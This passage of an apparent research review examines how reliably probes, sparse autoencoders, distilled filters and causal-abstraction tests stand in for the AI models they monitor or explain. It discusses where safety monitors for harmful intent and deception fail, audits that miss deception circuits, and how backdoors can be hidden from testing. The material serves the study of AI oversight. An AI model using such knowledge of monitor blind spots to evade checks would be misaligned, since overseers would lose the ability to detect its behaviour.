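Kramár and colleagues knew to test long prompts and could create as many as they needed, but developers may have only a few examples of a rare kind of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. On a different spam dataset, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the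 probes caught fewer cases at a strict limit on false alarms.

A language model also wrote extra positive examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Multiplying the number by ten or twenty made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style.

A shortage of examples also makes errors hard to measure. If a developer sets aside five real cases and the probe catches all five, the probe could still be missing up to 45% of such cases, at the 95% confidence level. Tyagi and Heimersheim avoided this problem because they tested on spam and dishonest answers, which are easy to collect.

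### Does an SAE lose what a safety monitor needs?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on the same kinds of prompts and on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks. Some of the new prompts, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters, only looked harmful.

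The researchers expected SAEs to help most on the new prompts. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns in its training data. They found the opposite:

| What the probe reads | AUROC on familiar prompts | AUROC on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The original activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| The SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| The reconstruction, after further SAE training on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |

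On new prompts, a probe on the original activation misordered about 0.1% of harmful-harmless pairs, while a probe on the reconstruction misordered about 5%. The loss in accuracy from using the reconstruction was over 25 times as large on new prompts as on familiar ones, so a developer who tested only familiar prompts would hardly have noticed it.

Probes on the SAE's features did worse too. A probe on a single feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, probes worked well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the SAE failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model has no single concept for it. Their team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these findings and negative results from other groups.

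Later results partly support them. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested GPT-4o on detecting harassment, violence and factual errors. Their SAE probes, which used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, usually beat ordinary probes on the last token's activation. But the SAE probes generalised worse in two of four tests on other kinds of text. Asking GPT-4o about the text before probing its activations worked about as well when there was plenty of training data, and generalised better, but required extra computation.

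*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports a similar loss on artificial activations with known features. Direct probes had an F1 score of 0.974 and the best SAE about 0.88, where F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. The direct probes covered only the 4,096 most common features, so their score doesn't extend to rare ones. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which tests deception detection on Gemma 2 27B, direct probes were only slightly better overall. SAE features improved some scores in a setting where signs of deception overlapped with other safety-related signals.

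SAEs haven't been reliable as a second monitor either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding SAE probes to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve on that combination. A second monitor that differs from the first helps only if it is right on cases the first gets wrong.

The case for SAE features is strongest when nobody has labelled examples of harm. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors that learn what safe prompts look like and flag unusual ones. Their two main detectors use SAE features. One or the other was the best method without labels on four of six models and a close second on the other two, with an AUROC between 0.794 and 0.937. An ordinary probe trained on labelled examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993 on the same models. SAE features therefore seem more useful for kinds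 of harm that developers haven't seen before than for kinds they can already label.

### Repairs aimed at the wrong cause

A less accurate surrogate can still be more useful for deciding what to repair in a model. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The SAE probe was less accurate than the ordinary one, but the researchers preferred it for finding which neurons to change. The SAE probe put large weights on a few features, while the ordinary probe spread its weight over thousands of numbers.

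A short list of features is easier to act on, but it can be wrong. Overseers can test it by checking whether changing those features fixes the behaviour. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), removing directions that an SAE had identified made a language model more resistant to harmful inputs without reducing its general reasoning ability. This is good evidence that the directions mattered, regardless of how accurately the SAE reconstructed the activations. It doesn't rule out a second cause, since a model may store the same information in two places.

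SAEs can also reveal faults in training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. The direct probes would probably have learned these patterns too, so the SAE may have contributed to the probes' near-perfect scores.

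The earlier three-rule example shows how a repair could go wrong. The network flagged too many of the agents that installed software, while the corrected rules passed them all, including the 5 harmful ones. A team that mistook the corrected rules for a description of the network would try to make the network flag more of these agents, which would worsen its over-flagging.

### False assurance

An auditor who finds nothing dangerous in a surrogate may conclude that the target is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers report finding no deception circuit after examining only 30% of a model's computations.

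Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such a circuit exists, that it could equally well be anywhere, and that the search would certainly find it in the part examined. If the circuit exists, the search still has a 70% chance of finding nothing. The probability that it exists after a clean result is therefore

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%

The clean result should lower the auditor's suspicion only from 50% to 41%. A clean search of 90% of the computations would lower it to 9%. Both figures assume that the surrogate reproduces the examined part perfectly. If the surrogate might have lost the circuit in that part too, a clean result is even weaker evidence.

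In another hypothetical case from the survey, a safety team examines the 1,000 SAE features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds that none contributes to deception. The team concludes that the model is safer, but the deception comes from features with harmless-sounding descriptions. A related failure is plausible because most of the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with artificial activations missed nearly all the rare features. Neither the hypothetical case nor the artificial data measures how often auditors have wrongly approved a real model.

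The survey also describes a real case in which careful explanations proved incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small neural networks had learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. In 2024, another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation that included both. No safety decision depended on those networks, but they were far smaller and easier to study than a frontier language model.

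## How can fidelity be tested or guaranteed?

The ideal safeguard would be a proof that a surrogate matches its target on every input. Jagielski and colleagues show that for some networks such a proof is impractical to obtain, either by querying the network or by studying its weights.

### Why exact copies are out of reach

Three neurons are enough to build a "bump", which both of their proofs use:

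bump(x) = ReLU(x − m + 1) + ReLU(x − m − 1) − 2 × ReLU(x − m)

This equals 1 when x is m, and 0 when x is at least 1 away from m in either direction.

Suppose a network checks each of four pixels with a bump, a function that equals 1 at one brightness level and 0 at all others. It adds the four results, subtracts 3 and turns negative totals into zero, so its output is above zero only if all four pixels have the right brightness. With 256 brightness levels, only one of 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) combinations works. Each query that returns zero rules out one combination, so in the worst case a tester would have to try them all. With k pixels and p levels, that takes about pᵏ queries. Someone could hide a backdoor, a secret input that makes a model misbehave, in the same way.

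Having the weights doesn't solve the problem. For example, a network could have four inputs, each set to 1 or 0 to include or leave out one of the numbers 3, 9, 14 and 20. The network adds up the included numbers and outputs 1 if the sum equals a target, and 0 otherwise. If the target is 26, the network outputs 1 for 3 + 9 + 14. If the target is 25, no selection adds up to it, so the network always outputs 0.

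Deciding whether two such networks are equivalent therefore means deciding whether any selection reaches the target. With 100 numbers, there are about 10³⁰ selections. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

These are worst cases. Jagielski and colleagues also copied real two-layer networks so precisely that the copies agreed with the originals on every test image. Their method needed very precise outputs, and the number of queries grew roughly with the number of inputs times the number of neurons. For deep networks with random weights, however, they cite a proof that methods like gradient descent need exponentially more examples as depth increases. It is unclear whether a trained language model is more like the two-layer networks or the random deep ones.

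### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

A random sample can still support a weaker guarantee. If a surrogate and its target agree on all of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.03% of inputs from the same source. But the tester would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by only one input in 4.3 billion.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee of this kind for SAEs, an upper limit on the original model's average cross-entropy that is calculated by running the model on SAE reconstructions. They measure cross-entropy in bits, so one extra bit means the right token got half the probability. They mix the model's predictions with uniform guessing to keep the loss on any text from being extremely large. For Llama 3 8B, the losses on two texts can then differ by at most 16.97 bits,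 a range they call Δ.

The derivation has three steps:

1. On any text, the original model's loss is at most the loss with the SAE plus the gap between the two. The same is true of the averages.
2. The researchers list every feature that the SAE uses on a separate calibration text, then restrict the SAE to that list. The restricted SAE behaves like the full one except on the share η of texts that need a missing feature. Even there, the two losses differ by at most Δ. So

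   original loss ≤ restricted SAE's loss + average gap + Δ × η

3. They measure the three terms on N new texts and add a margin for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a true average is at most Δ × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N) above the measured one, except with probability δ. Dividing a 5% risk of error among the three terms gives margins of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26 bits for 10,000 texts.

For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the limit is

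6.206 + 0.915 + 16.97 × 0.0029 + 0.75 = 7.92 bits

The amount of calibration text matters a lot. With an eighth as much, η rose from 0.29% to 24.7%, and the limit rose to 12.05 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a limit as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among about 128,000 tokens. The SAE at layer 20 passes this very low bar with 12.6 bits, although the model's top token with that SAE matched the original's only 36% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that measuring the original model's loss gives a much tighter limit of 5.5 bits at layer 30's sample size. They use the SAE to find out whether it preserves enough to support any limit at all. For that question, the measured gap of 0.915 bits is probably more useful than the total.

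The limit also doesn't penalise some departures from the model. If a reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.2 bits on every text, the first term would fall by 0.2 and the gap would rise by 0.2, so the total would be the same as for a perfect reconstruction.

Like reconstruction error, the limit can't show whether the features are meaningful or whether the model uses them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that the gap grew substantially when they reassigned the feature strengths to the wrong features. But they note that a dictionary of meaningless features could be just as sensitive to this change, and comparisons with partly random SAEs more directly test whether the features are meaningful.

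The guarantee covers only texts like those in the sample, which came from the web. The researchers had to take new measurements to learn how the limit changed on other texts. It stayed below the uniform-guessing level when they replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but not when all the tokens were random.

Even within the sampled distribution, an average can hide rare failures. If one text in 1,000 had the largest possible loss of 16.97 bits, the average would rise by only 0.017 bits. In one test, the researchers dropped every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in calibration, about 14% of the dictionary. About 89% of test texts needed at least one of these features, yet the SAE's average loss rose by only 0.0001 bits. The certificate therefore wouldn't reveal that an SAE had missed rare features.

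### Swapping internal values

As the XOR example showed, interventions on intermediate steps can distinguish systems whose outputs match. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network, provides a systematic test of this kind. It is called an interchange intervention, and in the version by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, it works as follows:

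1. Pair an internal value in the surrogate with one in the target.
2. Run both systems on a "source" input and record the paired values.
3. Run both on a different "base" input, but overwrite the paired values with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the outputs.

Their example is a network that decides whether two inputs, a and b, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). The surrogate is an algorithm that stores a and b separately and then checks that both are 1. The network has two units:

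first unit = 0.45a + 0.05b

second unit = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network outputs "true" if the sum is more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose the base is a = 0, b = 1, the source is a = 1, b = 0, and we swap in the first value from the source. The algorithm now has 1 and 1, so it outputs "true". The network has 0.45 from the source and 0.5 from the base, which sum to 0.95, so it outputs "false". The two systems disagree on 6 of the 32 swaps, even though they agree on every ordinary input. After a single training update, the network gave the same outputs on the four ordinary inputs but matched the algorithm on all 32 swaps.

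The surrogate can also be another network. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) makes the same swap in a teacher and a student, and trains the student to match the teacher's resulting output.

In a large network, a single value is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use a reversible map to translate the activation into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and translate back. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this operation formally. The method's main weakness is that researchers usually train the map to make the swaps succeed.

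Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it, if the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. When values are swapped in from another input, such a map can then produce an activation that gives the algorithm's answer. The proof doesn't imply that the map will work on new inputs, but in their experiments, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for choosing the right name in a sentence on 100% of held-out swaps.

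The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Adapting their example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records the subject's gender, −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and later layers ignore it. The second controls the verb. Negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". The two subjects have activations (−2, −1) and (2, −1), so both get "is". Replacing the first activation's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the second's gives (0, 1), and the model writes "are". Gender now seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses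 it that way. The researchers found such "parasite features" in pretrained models doing grammar and two-digit addition.

No ordinary input in this example produces the activation (0, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions can create unnatural activations like this one. Some are harmless, but others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

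In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models, and these pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. When the pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons, 81–100% of successful swaps trained on these models for a pronoun task worked mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such activity. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted kind of swap on a verb task. The low figures are reassuring, but the check behind them was unreliable for pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range.

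Two controls would make a successful swap test more convincing. One is to train a map on a copy of the network with random weights, and the other is to train a map for an algorithm the network can't plausibly be using, such as choosing a plural verb by gender. If either control scores well, the match probably comes from the map rather than the network.

### Reporting what a student lost

Developers can also say which tests they ran and which they skipped. The statement of losses that Wang proposes, called a Distillation Loss Statement, has eight items. For the half-billion-parameter safety filter that da Cruz Filho and colleagues distilled from Llama Guard, it might look like this:

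| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Blocking harmful prompts on ordinary processors |
| Primary metric | Harmful prompts blocked: 70.8%, against 73.6% for Llama Guard |
| Critical capabilities beyond that metric | Resisting disguised requests, and letting harmless prompts through |
| Preservation targets | Llama Guard's verdicts on the training prompts |
| Stress distributions | Adversarial prompts and harmless prompts |
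| Observed or unmeasured losses | 2.8 points fewer harmful prompts blocked; unknown whether both miss the same ones |
| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Training overruled Llama Guard when it passed prompts from collections of harmful requests |
| Deployment implication | An audit of Llama Guard doesn't show which prompts the filter will miss |

Wang considers five objections, including that distillation always loses something. Wang replies that developers need only name the losses that matter for the intended use. Wang agrees that a benchmark score may be enough for a low-risk task, and says the developers' statement can then be very short. Critics might also say that the measurements would be costly and inconsistent. Wang would standardise the questions but not the acceptable answers, since a calibration error that is tolerable in a toy classifier may not be tolerable in a medical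 assistant.

Developers can't fully compare a student model with a closed teacher, but they can sample the teacher's answers and refusals and disclose what they couldn't measure. When the student differs from its teacher because it corrects a fault, they can label the difference as intended.

The reply about thresholds leaves a large gap because the developer decides which capabilities are critical and how much loss is acceptable. An honest statement can therefore still omit the loss that matters most, though it would make some omissions easier to spot. For example, a reader of the table above would know to ask which prompts the filter misses.

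### The least evidence for each use

How much evidence a surrogate needs depends on what people want to conclude from it. Joshi and colleagues arrange conclusions on a ladder, with associations at the bottom, the effects of interventions in the middle, and counterfactuals about single cases at the top. For example, a counterfactual conclusion could be that changing a certain activation would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that had succeeded. Evidence for conclusions on one rung doesn't justify conclusions on the rung above.

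The table covers the four uses of surrogates and divides explanation into several claims. "Published" means experiments or proofs support the requirement, and "inference" means it rests on argument or simple arithmetic. Each entry is a minimum. If the target's answers vary between runs, any agreement score also needs to be compared with the target's agreement with itself. A claim that a student imitates one particular teacher also needs the independent-teacher control.

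| Use of the surrogate | Least evidence needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution, when people test the cheap monitor itself | Accuracy on labelled examples of each kind of input it will meet | Published: Kramár and colleagues' tests on short and long attacks |
| Substitution, when people rely on tests of the expensive monitor | Agreement case by case, especially on harmful cases that the expensive monitor catches | Inference from counting errors |
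| Second opinion | Extra harmful cases caught by the pair, with the false-alarm rate held fixed | Published: Cunningham and colleagues' tests of monitor pairs |
| Training signal | New human judgements of the highest-scoring responses, repeated during training | Partly published: Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization, but the schedule of human checks is inference |
| Explanation: where the target fails | Agreement on the target's errors and on unfamiliar inputs | Published: Lal and Mithal on errors, Friedman and colleagues on unfamiliar inputs |
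| Explanation: the target uses a property | Removal of all the information a linear probe can find, compared with random removal | Published: Elazar and colleagues, and Jiang |
| Explanation: the target follows certain steps | Matching results after swaps, using a linear map and the two controls described above | Partly published: proofs and experiments show that weaker tests fail, but the choice of controls is inference |
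| Explanation: an open model's reasons are also a closed model's | Similar responses from both models to the same edits, on the prompts in question | Published for short answers by Chlenski and colleagues; inference for longer ones |
| Explanation: the target has no dangerous mechanism | Success at finding similar mechanisms planted in the target, and an estimate of how much of the target the search covered | Inference |
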